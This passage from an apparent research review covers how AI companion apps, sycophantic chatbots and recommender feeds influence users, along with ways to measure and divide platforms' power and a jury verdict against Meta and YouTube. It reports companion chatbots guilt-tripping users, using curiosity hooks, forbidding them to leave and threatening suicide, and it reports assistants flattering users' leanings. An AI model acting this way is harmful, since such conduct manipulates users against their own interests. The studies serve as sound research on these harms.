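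To see how apps respond to a goodbye, the team held 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side for four exchanges before the researchers sent a stock goodbye. They classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss or ignored the goodbye. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

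These differences suggest that firms have some choice in how their apps reply, since Chai competes for the same users as PolyBuzz. But the audit can't show why the replies differ. On some apps the researchers talked to popular characters, and a possessive reply may have come from the character's script rather than from training for retention. One wellness app is also too small a sample to show that a different business model prevents manipulation.

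The team then ran an experiment in which about 1,160 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built by the researchers on GPT-4, then said goodbye. They received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines results from both experiments.

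| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Asks why the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

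Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The curiosity hook had the largest effect, increasing time by 1.02 standard deviations and messages by 1.31. The others increased time by 0.38 to 0.60 standard deviations. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

Part of the hook's effect is almost automatic, because users who are promised one more thing tend to ask what it is. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra engagement. Curiosity did for the hook, and anger explained some of the extra messages in every manipulative condition. The team read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them, the user had repeated that they wanted to leave, and many users were simply being polite to the chatbot.

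The last column suggests that competition might eliminate the crudest of these tactics but leave the most effective one in place. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a platform limits its addictiveness because users can see how addictive it is and go elsewhere. People who read the pleading or controlling replies said they would be more likely to quit. But the hook that held people longest had no detectable effect on their intention to quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. These were intentions about a fictional app, however, and none of the experiments checked whether anyone came back the next day.

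### Attachments that stay with one app

Some firms make it hard to leave in ways unrelated to goodbyes. Rauh and colleagues audited five companion apps for dark patterns, which are designs that benefit the firm at the user's expense by changing the choices or information she gets. They chose the most widely used apps that focus on relationships and let users customize a character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script through each app while signing up, before paying and after subscribing, and others annotated the recordings.

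All five apps contained many of them. The team counted 87 cases involving the flow of information alone, such as misleading claims or key facts that appeared late. Linky has daily tasks and slot-machine games, and its users receive unprompted messages from what appear to be other people. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement whenever someone opens a chat, and suggests similar characters when they close it. Replika's character keeps a diary, which adds to the illusion that it keeps living while the app is closed. An audit of an app's contents can't measure how much any feature changes what users do.

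In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared extracts from their chats. They found that the chatbots escalated intimacy, asked users to look after them and coaxed users to keep talking. Some pushed unwanted sexual exchanges. One sent messages threatening suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The participants volunteered, many after seeing notices on Reddit, RedNote or Discord, so the study doesn't show how common these behaviors are.

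A user's bond with a Replika character benefits Replika but not a rival companion app such as Nomi. The habit of opening one particular app also benefits only the firm that creates it, whereas a taste for chess benefits every app that shows chess. The bond also weakens later competition, because even a better companion on another app would be unfamiliar to the user.

Knox and colleagues' definition of harm only partly fits this market. They compare the user's life with how it would have gone without the companion, and with how it would have gone if the firm had designed the companion more responsibly. If a user has three companions, both comparisons leave the other two in place, so they can miss harm the three cause together, as the single-firm baseline can for the five feeds.

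### What an agreeable assistant does to decisions

Sycophancy may push people further in the direction they already lean. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this in March 2026 with 1,510 Americans and 30 decisions, including investing money, sharing a prize and estimating a tax bill. Each person faced ten of the decisions and first stated which way they leaned. They then either decided alone or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. In some chats, the chatbot had instructions to help the person feel confident about their leaning.

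Even without those instructions, the chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning, and 62% of the considerations it raised were on that side. With the instructions, these figures rose to 59 points and 77%.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. This measure does not include how people feel about political parties. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 gap among people who decided alone. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap.

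The likely explanation is that a biased adviser can still be informative. If 38% of the considerations go against someone's leaning, some will probably be new to her. Someone who leans towards putting all her savings into shares has already thought about the possible gains, so a brief mention of the risks may affect her more than several more arguments in favour. Consistent with this, errors on questions with a correct answer were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a chat with the ordinary chatbot.

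Sycophancy can still be harmful. The chatbot instructed to encourage people had no significant effect on the gap compared with no chat, but it left people about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary chatbot did. Whether its flattery looks harmful therefore depends on the baseline, and a less flattering assistant is the more relevant baseline for a firm deciding how to train its model or a user choosing between two assistants.

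The tasks also leave out much of what worries people. They were short, had clear instructions and mostly involved small sums, whereas a person deciding whether to leave her husband may spend weeks talking to an assistant that has only her account of the marriage.

### What it does to conversations with other people

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, studied personal problems over a longer period. They gave the same version of GPT-4o different styles. The sycophantic style affirmed the user's views, the neutral style took no side and, in some studies, a challenging style argued back. Because language models tend towards sycophancy, the team ran each neutral reply through the model a second time to remove any leftover validation.

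In one study, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral version, then imagined discussing it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who talked to the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 standard deviations).

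In the three-week main experiment, 1,364 people were assigned to one of the three styles or to no AI, and those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, but they didn't spend less time with other people.

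Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to participants comparing the AI with the people in their lives. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by those people than by the AI, with a gap of 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The smaller gap statistically accounts for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. This is suggestive, because the team didn't assign people to feel understood. The effect on satisfaction is also small and comes from a measure the team had registered as exploratory. The team deliberately chose conversation topics that involved questionable decisions, where sycophancy should matter most.

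If the result holds up, a sycophantic assistant does harm that its owner has little reason to measure. A user who now finds her friends hard work brings that feeling to every conversation, including those with people who have never used the assistant. Several sycophantic assistants might contribute to that feeling, and each firm would see only her good rating.

The two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. An assistant could help someone estimate her tax bill more accurately and also make her sister seem less sympathetic to her.

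### Whether firms supply more flattery and users want it

Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs that the market was making assistants more sycophantic. They sent the 60 opening messages from their experiment, one for each leaning on each decision, to 54 other models from eight companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI. The average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, and far less sycophantic than the one they had instructed to encourage people. Newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones.

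This is the best evidence here against a race to flatter users, but it has limits. The researchers gave every model the same system prompt (the standing instructions that set a chatbot's manner), which they wrote to imitate products like ChatGPT. The firms' own apps may differ more from one another than the models did in this test. The comparison also covers only first replies, so it would miss an assistant that started out balanced but gave way once the user objected.

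People rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. Ibrahim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their study, 500 people talked briefly to unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those people mainly said it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

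The studies gave participants different choices, however. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could compare a fairly flattering chatbot with an extremely flattering one, mostly while working on someone else's puzzles. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants compared a flattering chatbot with two that avoided flattery, while discussing their own problems. Both results make sense if most people like some validation but dislike too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best.

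If so, firms that compete for approval would stop short of extreme flattery, and they might all stop in roughly the same place. The other 45% of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred a neutral or challenging version, so a firm could instead specialize in serving them, much as the learners do in Dean and colleagues' model. The two groups would then use different assistants that gave them what they wanted, but this might do little for the people who most needed to hear an objection.

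### Why a second assistant may not give a second opinion

Someone who distrusts one assistant can ask another. How much this helps depends on whether the assistants make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of three assistants endorses a bad plan with probability 0.7 and a good plan with probability 0.9. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If their answers are independent, all three endorse a bad plan with probability

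0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34.

If their answers are perfectly correlated, the probability is 0.7, and asking the second and third assistants adds nothing. The middle column of the table shows a case in between, where the three are equally likely to share one answer or to answer independently.

| | Independent | In between | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three endorse a bad plan | 34% | 52% | 70% |
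| All three endorse a good plan | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Chance that a plan is good if all three endorse it | 68% | 61% | 56% |
| At least one endorses a bad plan | 97% | 84% | 70% |

The third row assumes that half of all plans are good. Three endorsements from independent assistants should raise the user's confidence from 50% to 68%. If the assistants' answers are perfectly correlated, three endorsements should raise it only to 56%, the same as a single endorsement. If she treats correlated answers as independent, she will be too confident, and she has no easy way to tell which kind she is getting.

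The last row describes a user who keeps asking until an assistant agrees with her. Independent assistants are worse for her, because she finds support for a bad plan 97% of the time instead of 70%. A variety of assistants therefore protects people who pay attention to objections, but makes it easier for people who want approval to find it.

Some correlation is likely, because firms train their models on overlapping text and by similar methods, and all the models may learn from people who prefer agreement. The user adds to it if she tells all three assistants that she is keen to quit her job, since each then gets the same cue. Conlon and Schwardmann found that even a chatbot's first reply was 23 percentage points more likely to include an argument if it matched the leaning in the user's opening message. She might get a better second opinion by leaving out her own view, or by telling the second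 assistant that she leans the other way. Software agents that consult several assistants for a user could do this routinely.

The 54 models' similar average scores don't show how correlated their answers are. Two assistants could each devote 62% of their arguments to the user's side and still raise quite different objections. Researchers would have to compare the models' answers to each question, and Conlon and Schwardmann's 60 messages would be a reasonable starting point.

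None of these studies reports how many people use several assistants or tests how using several affects a person. Two come fairly close. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could encounter both GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, but on different decisions, and OpenAI makes both models. Ibrahim and colleagues' 500 participants discussed one problem with three chatbots, but all three ran on the same model, and the team asked participants which chatbot they preferred, not what they had decided to do.

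A direct test could extend Conlon and Schwardmann's design by having some people consult one assistant before each decision and others consult two or three from different firms. If the extra assistants raised new considerations, the gap between people with opposite leanings should narrow by more than 0.22 standard deviations. If they mostly repeated the first one, people might become more certain without making better decisions.

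## Measuring one firm's power and dividing joint influence

The three-platform experiment tested five rankers, but a regulator may instead want to know how much a firm could influence people if it chose to, regardless of what its feed does now. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a way to measure this. The measure works fairly well for one firm at a time, but the results for several firms can add up to much more or much less than their joint influence, so dividing that influence among them requires an additional rule.

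### The largest average change

To apply the definition, an investigator chooses a population U, a set F of actions that the firm could take, the data z(u) to record about each person u, and a way to measure the distance between two sets of data. Performative power is then

P = the maximum, over actions f in F, of the average over people u of distance(z(u), z_f(u)),

where z(u) describes a person's behaviour as things stand and z_f(u) describes what it would have been if the firm had taken action f.

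In an invented example, a feed has four viewers, and the data are the minutes each spends on political clips per day. The firm could move those clips up or down the feed.

| Viewer | Now | Politics moved down | Politics moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Ben | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Cara | 20 | 10 | 26 |
| Dev | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Average distance from now | | 6 | 5 |

If these are the only two actions, the firm's performative power is 6 minutes. Moving politics up leaves total viewing at 60 minutes, because Ben and Dev watch less while Ann and Cara watch more. Comparing only averages would show no effect, even though the typical viewer's watch time changed by 5 minutes.

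The investigator's choices can determine the result. If F included removing all political clips, and nobody looked for them elsewhere, the firm's power would rise to 15 minutes, so it makes sense to limit F to changes the firm might plausibly make. The population could also be the people who make the clips, with z(u) recording the length or subject of their videos. To measure preference shifts, z(u) would have to record users' choices from a fixed menu instead of minutes, and do so long enough after the change for their tastes to respond.

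Researchers can sometimes use a model instead of an experiment to find the largest change a platform can cause. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models a platform that decides whose posts each user sees and tries to steer collective action towards a target. Showing people more about users who are strongly inclined to act raises total action, and showing them more about reluctant users lowers it. Two extreme networks therefore produce the highest and lowest totals the platform can bring about.

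The definition doesn't require deciding which firms belong to the market, the question that divided the parties in *FTC v. Meta*. If a regulator overlooks a competitor, the measured responses will still reflect its presence, since people who can go elsewhere react differently to a change. P is also easy to bound from below, because the effect of any single action in F is at most P. But P describes what a firm could do from its current position, so a firm may have great power without ever having used it.

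Performative power, P, also limits what a firm can gain by steering its users. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained in the ordinary way on past data has a loss at most 4LP above the lowest the firm could achieve by also accounting for its influence, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. When P is close to zero, the firm gains little by steering users and can simply learn what they like.

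### Monopoly, personalization and competition

Hardt and colleagues test the definition on a model in which people adapt to win a favourable decision from an algorithm. For example, suppose that the only video platform promotes long videos, that promotion is worth 10 to a creator, and that each minute she adds to a video's natural length costs her 1. She will add up to ten minutes to qualify. If she could earn 4 by making podcasts instead, promotion would be worth only 6 more than her alternative, so she would add at most six minutes.

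In general, performative power is at most 2L times this surplus, where L is now the largest distance a person can move per unit of cost. The factor of 2 is needed because the current rule may already have pulled someone as far as she will go in one direction, and a new rule could pull her equally far in the other. A monopolist has the most power because its users have the most to lose by refusing, and a good enough outside option removes that power.

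Personalization increases a platform's power because a single rule can't push everyone to their limit. Suppose three creators, none of whom has adapted yet, make videos that naturally run 2, 8 and 14 minutes, and each will add up to six minutes. If the platform requires 14 minutes, the first creator gives up, the second adds six minutes and the third already qualifies, so the average increase is two minutes. No other single requirement produces a larger average. If the platform could set separate requirements of 8, 14 and 20 minutes, all three would add six. A feed that ranks separately for each viewer has a similar advantage.

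Two competing platforms can both have a performative power of zero. Suppose they offer the same service, creators go to whichever has the lower requirement, and neither platform will set a requirement at which it loses money. Competition drives both requirements down to the break-even level. A platform that then asked for more would lose its creators to the other, and they would leave their videos unchanged. It couldn't ask for less without losing money, so neither platform can change anyone's videos. Hardt and colleagues compare this to Bertrand competition, a standard model in which two sellers of identical goods undercut each other until neither makes a profit.

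Creators can be influenced even when each firm has zero power. They pad their videos to meet the common requirement, and many would pad them further if both platforms raised it together. The result also depends on the two services being perfect substitutes and on each creator choosing only one. A viewer with four feeds doesn't have to choose, so if one app's feed gets worse, she may spend less time on it but still be influenced by it.

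In another of the paper's models, people divide themselves at random among the firms. Power does add up in this model, because no two firms influence the same person. With four firms, each has a quarter of a monopolist's power, and if they collude, together they have all of it. As the number of firms grows, the Nash equilibrium approaches a stable point.

### Estimates from display positions

An outsider can rarely change a platform's algorithm, but the way platforms display content creates natural experiments. A ranking model gives items continuous scores, which the platform turns into separate positions, so two items with almost equal scores can end up in different positions. Comparing items that narrowly reached the top position with items that narrowly missed it gives an estimate of the effect of the position itself.

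Hardt and colleagues call their version discrete display design. They define F to include small score changes that are enough to swap the top two items for every user. If one user's feed doesn't affect what another consumes, performative power is at least as large as the average effect of the swap. They apply this to a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), in which the top position received 0.0048 more clicks per showing than the next one down, an increase of 21% over the lower position's average of about 0.023.

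Applying this to feeds raises two difficulties. The comparison is most reliable for items with nearly equal scores, and a swap may matter less when one item suits the user far better. People also share what they see, so changing one person's feed can affect their friends.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment with a browser extension that rearranged search results for 85 people between September 2023 and January 2024. At each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two results or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. The analysis covers 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google. Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a loss of 44%. Moving it down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points.

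Whichever result came first received the most clicks on average, even when the extension had moved it there, so each order was close to a stable point. Google's own order still seemed to match what people wanted best, since its top result did better in first place than the others did when moved there.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues were interested in the European Commission's case against Google, in which the Commission fined the company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. Google had moved rival services down and put its own in prominent boxes. On searches where a shopping box normally appeared, showing advertisements and boxes reduced clicks on the top result by 44%. Moving that result down as well brought the total reduction to 66%. These searches produced only 3.2% of the clicks, or about 1,500 across all versions of the page, so both figures are less certain than those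 for simple swaps.

To get from clicks to Google's power over a rival site, they multiply the effect by its reach. Suppose 80% of the site's traffic comes through Google, 70% of that arrives while it ranks in the top two, and the average loss there is 0.8 × 66%. Google can then redirect

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 66% ≈ 30%

of the site's traffic. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw the lesson that a firm needs both a strong effect on its own pages and a large share of the relevant traffic. The same multiplication would be riskier for a person with several feeds. If one app supplies 30% of her political clips and could remove 40% of those, it appears to control 12% of her political viewing, but she might find similar clips on the other apps.

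*Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, designed to study why platforms rely on advertising. When an extension hid 82% of the ads, time on Facebook rose by 6%. Facebook could presumably make the same change, so its power over time spent is at least about 6% of normal use among people like these. This effect is small for such a drastic change to the page, whereas a small change on Google had a large effect on what people clicked. The platforms differ, but firms may find it easier to redirect users' attention than to increase the time they spend.

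The researchers recruited participants for the search experiment personally or by email, so the exact percentages may not apply to the public. More importantly here, neither experiment measured tastes. Someone may click on a different shop because it is at the top of the page, even if her tastes haven't changed.

### Attentional agency

*Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) examines how much control a user has over what she sees, whereas performative power describes the firm's influence. It defines attentional agency as the ability to direct one's attention according to one's own desires, goals and intentions. Its model has a user, a platform, and an "advocate", such as an advertiser, influencer or public health agency, that wants the user's attention.

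Each item has one value for the user and another for the advocate, and items near the top of the page count for more because she is more likely to notice them. The platform chooses an order that maximizes

λ × (total value to the user) + (1 − λ) × (total value to the advocate),

where λ is the weight it gives to the user. "Pull" is the value she receives as a fraction of what she would receive at λ = 1. "Push" is the advocate's value as a fraction of what it would receive at λ = 0.

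In an invented example, a woman gives the first item her full attention, gives the second item half as much, and never reaches the third.

| Item | Value to her | Value to the advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| Chess clip | 10 | 0 |
| News from a friend | 6 | 2 |
| Advertisement | 2 | 7 |

At λ = ½, the platform shows the chess clip and then the advertisement. The user gets 10 + 1 = 11. The clip followed by her friend's news would have given her 13, so pull is 11/13, or 85%. The advertiser gets 3.5 out of a possible 8, so push is 44%. If the two parties wanted the same items, both measures could be 100%.

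Platforms already estimate these values to rank items, so they could report pull and push without collecting new data. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that regulators require such reports, broken down by group, and that platforms let users pay for a version without push.

Pull compares the feed with the best one this platform could build from what it knows about the user, so a platform that knows little about her can score 100% with a poor feed. Pull also relies on values inferred from her behaviour, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that these inferred values may be a bad guide to her well-being. If her values have shifted, pull is calculated from the new ones, so a recommender that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist and then served him conspiracy theories could score 100%.

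The definitions cover one user, one advocate and one platform at a time. Four feeds could each have a pull of 85% and all show the woman the same advertisement. She might mind the repetition much more than any single showing, but none of the four scores would measure it.

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) measures a user's control more directly. It defines "reachability" as how far she can change her recommendations by editing her own history, and "stability" as how little they change when other users edit their histories. In its experiments, adding randomness to a recommender gave users more control over their own recommendations but also let other people influence those recommendations more. Someone with several feeds would need reachability on each one, because editing her history on one app usually doesn't affect her recommendations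 on the others.

### Why effects measured one firm at a time don't add up

Suppose two platforms, A and B, both recommend chess content to the same woman. Let the outcome be 0 if her taste stays the same and 1 if she comes to like chess. In the first case, seeing chess on either platform is enough to make her like it. In the second, she comes to like it only if she sees it on both.

| | Either platform is enough | Both platforms are needed |
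|---|---|---|
| Only A pushes | 1 | 0 |
| Only B pushes | 1 | 0 |
| Both push | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing one while the other stays | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two removal effects | 0 | 2 |

If either platform alone is enough to shift a user's taste toward chess, removing one changes nothing because the other still shifts it. An investigator who tested the two firms separately would clear both, although the user would never have come to like chess without their influence. If the shift requires both platforms, removing either one prevents all of it, so the same investigator would attribute the whole shift to each firm, counting it twice.

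Testing each platform on people who use no other produces the opposite errors. It counts the shift twice when either platform alone would cause it and misses the shift when both are needed.

Performative power has the same problem if both platforms now promote chess and the only action in F is to stop. If either platform's promotion is enough to shape her taste, each has zero power over it, but together they have a power of 1. The padded videos fit this pattern, since no platform could change them alone. If both platforms are needed, each has a power of 1, and so do the two together. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner leave to later research how the measure behaves when firms merge or share owners. These cases suggest that a merger could raise measured power from 0 to 1 or leave it unchanged.

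Most real cases probably lie in between, as in the retraining example, where one chess platform raised viewing by 4 minutes and two together raised it by 24. In the search experiment, the effects of two changes by a single firm overlapped. Moving the top result down reduced its clicks by 44% across all searches, but by only 22 more percentage points on searches where advertisements and boxes had already reduced them by 44%.

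### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group achieves together. Applied to platforms, it imagines them joining one at a time and gives each one credit for what it adds when it joins. Because the result depends on the order, the rule averages over every possible order:

share of platform i = average over all orders of (effect of i and the platforms before it − effect of the platforms before it).

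Two platforms can join in two orders. If either platform alone is enough to produce the shift, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0. If both are needed, these amounts are reversed. In both cases each platform averages ½ across the two orders, and the shares add up to the actual shift of 1. In the retraining example, each platform adds 4 minutes if it joins first and 20 if it joins second, so its share is 12 of the 24 minutes.

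The rule also divides the 30-unit fall in polarization in the invented factorial experiment, where Facebook, X and Reddit had separate effects of 6, 10 and 4. Averaging over the six possible orders gives shares of about 9.8 for Facebook, 13.8 for X and 6.3 for Reddit. Each platform's share is its separate effect, plus half of its interaction with each other platform and a third of the three-way interaction.

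Shares can also be negative. In the urn example, suppose half the population would be chess fans without either system. S1 alone raises this to 80%, S2 alone lowers it to 40%, and the two together bring it to about 67%. S1's share of the change is then about +28 percentage points and S2's about −12. The net rise of 17 points would give little indication of the size of each system's influence.

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the joint effect, two platforms that always add the same amount as each other get equal shares, and a platform that never adds anything gets nothing. Finally, if an effect is the sum of two others, each platform's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two. Anyone who rejects one of these conditions would have to defend a different way of splitting interactions.

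The rule is hard to apply in practice, mainly because it needs the effect of every combination of platforms. There are 8 combinations for three platforms, 32 for five and 256 for eight, including the one with no platforms. The factorial experiment with three platforms already required about 106,000 people. If researchers assumed that only pairs of platforms interact, they would have 16 quantities to estimate for five platforms instead of 32, but they would need evidence for that assumption.

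They would also have to decide what it means for a platform to be absent. If they blocked Instagram, the user would move some of her time to other feeds, and the effect of the remaining platforms would include that extra use. If they replaced Instagram's ranking with a neutral one, she might divide her time as before, but they would have to choose a neutral ranking, which raises the same difficulty as choosing a baseline.

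The shares also depend on who counts as a platform. Suppose Facebook, Instagram and X could each shift a user's taste on their own. If each app counts separately, each gets a third, so Meta's two apps get two thirds. If Meta counts as one participant, it gets half. Counting owners seems more sensible if the aim is to divide a bill among firms, each of which could have changed all its own apps.

A more serious objection is that equal shares hide the difference between the two chess cases. If both platforms are needed to cause the shift, a regulator can prevent it by changing one of them, and should probably choose whichever would be cheaper to change. If either platform is enough, the regulator has to change both. The Shapley value assigns each platform ½ in both cases, so it can't guide that decision.

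It may still be a reasonable way to divide a fine or the cost of a remedy. When either firm alone was enough to cause the shift, each can truthfully say that it would have happened anyway. When both were needed, each can truthfully say that it was harmless alone. Neither is a good reason for nobody to pay for a shift that the two firms caused together.

For other purposes, it would help to report three numbers for each platform: its effect alone, the effect lost when it is removed from the full set, and its Shapley share. In the chess example these are 1, 0 and ½ when either platform is enough, and 0, 1 and ½ when both are needed. A regulator could then tell the two cases apart without any data beyond what the Shapley value already requires.

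### Large influence and undue influence

None of these numbers measures whether the influence was wrong. Suppose one feed introduces a woman to documentaries she is glad to have found, and another uses her loneliness to get her interested in gambling clips. Each might change her viewing by the same number of hours and so have the same measured effect. Hardt and colleagues treat performative power as a sign of potential harm and say any conclusion about actual harm needs further argument.

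They show how the choice of distance can supply part of that argument. For example, a platform may want to promote creators whose videos naturally run at least ten minutes. If it knows that creators will add up to six minutes to qualify, it will require 16. A creator whose videos naturally run ten minutes then has to add six, and the burden of doing so cancels out everything she gains from promotion. If the distance measures the burden of adapting, a large distance also means a large harm. This works when the harm is a known burden, but it is much harder to apply to a change in what someone likes.

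Other proposals concern how the influence came about. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) considers an institution that lets people respond to one model while using a different one to determine their outcomes. For example, a platform might tell creators that it rewards careful research while ranking by outrage. The paper treats this deception as a separate dimension of control that doesn't require a measure of performative power. Even a small firm could deceive its users badly, and a large firm could be open about its methods while shifting many people's tastes.

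Carroll and colleagues' safe shifts instead compare where a person's tastes end up with a course that someone is willing to trust. Push measures how far a feed serves somebody else's aims, which is closer to the idea of undue influence than an average change in minutes is. But push can be high even when a health agency gives useful advice, and a feed can have a pull of 100% while serving tastes it manipulated someone into having. Reachability would show that a user can't undo what a feed has learned about her, but not whether she would want to.

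A firm's share of a joint effect can differ from its share of the responsibility. Suppose both chess platforms were needed to shift the woman's taste, and A was honest about what it was promoting while B disguised paid promotion as advice from friends. Their Shapley shares are still ½ each. A jury weighing the firms' conduct might think B should bear most of the responsibility, but it would be relying on a judgement about deception, which no measure of the size of the shift includes.

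## A jury divides responsibility between Meta and YouTube

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed or operated their apps. It assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility for the resulting harm and YouTube 30%. The plaintiff, identified in court papers as K.G.M., is 20 and said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. She sued in 2023, alleging that addictive use of the apps had contributed to depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

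### One user and four apps

K.G.M. also used TikTok and Snapchat and sued the companies behind them. Both settled before the trial began in late January, so the jury judged the conduct of only two of the four companies.

All four had earlier asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to end the case without a trial, but she refused. According to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), K.G.M. testified that Instagram's infinite scroll had harmed her, that YouTube's autoplay had contributed to her addiction and that TikTok's endless scrolling had interfered with her sleep. For Snapchat, Kuhl relied on an expert, Dr Bagot, who pointed to features such as filters that alter a user's appearance and "Snapstreaks", which reward friends for exchanging messages every day.

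Kuhl let the claim against Snap go forward because K.G.M. had used Snapchat and Bagot thought its features could cause harms like hers. This shows that Snapchat might have contributed, but not how much. Bagot's evidence also covered features that several of the apps share, which makes the apps' effects harder to tell apart. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, objected that K.G.M. was unwell before she joined TikTok. Kuhl answered that a jury could still decide whether TikTok had made her worse.

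A trial about one person has no comparison group, unlike a field experiment. Nobody could observe how K.G.M.'s adolescence would have gone without one of the four apps.

### Design without content

K.G.M.'s lawyers concentrated on features they said would "hook" young users, including endless feeds, autoplay and notifications (Hindustan Times, *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*). Jurors had to disregard the posts and videos because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the instruction that jurors could not hold a company liable for letting third-party content appear on its platform or for "recommending any third-party content" to her.

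The instruction excluded much of what a recommender does. Jurors could hold Meta liable for a feed that never ended, but not for recommending dieting clips, even if Instagram's ranking had gradually led her to them from dance clips. The verdict is therefore about something close to Ichihashi and Kim's "addictiveness", and is not evidence that either company changed which items she liked.

Content and design are hard to separate in practice, since an endless feed holds someone's attention only if the next item appeals to her. Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long defended Section 230, calls the distinction "illusory" in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. Kuhl thinks a feature such as infinite scroll can cause harm whatever the user is watching. Researchers could test this by showing people the same posts in a feed that ends and in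 one that doesn't.

### What counts as a substantial factor

A common way to test whether something caused a harm is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it, which lawyers call the "but-for" test. In California, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The state's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause.

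The two tests usually give the same answer, as California's Supreme Court said in an asbestos case, *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997). They can differ when each of several causes would have been enough by itself. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed. Under the but-for test, neither person who started a fire is liable, because the other fire would have burned the house down anyway, but both can be liable under the substantial-factor test. The same applies to the chess example when either platform is enough to create the taste. When both platforms are needed, both are causes under either test.

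Suppose any two of the four apps would have made K.G.M.'s use compulsive, but no single app would have. Removing one would leave three, which would still harm her, so none of the four is a but-for cause. The usual exception for causes that are each sufficient alone doesn't apply either. A juror could still reasonably call each app a substantial factor, because each contributed to the combined effect that harmed her.

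K.G.M. also claimed that the companies had failed to warn users. Her mother testified that she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone" if she had known of the dangers. If that is right, one effective warning from any of the four companies could have kept K.G.M. away from all four apps, at least on a phone. Each company's failure to warn would then have been necessary for the harm, even if no single app's design was. According to LexBlog, the defendants replied that no warning would have changed her behaviour.

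### The companies' arguments

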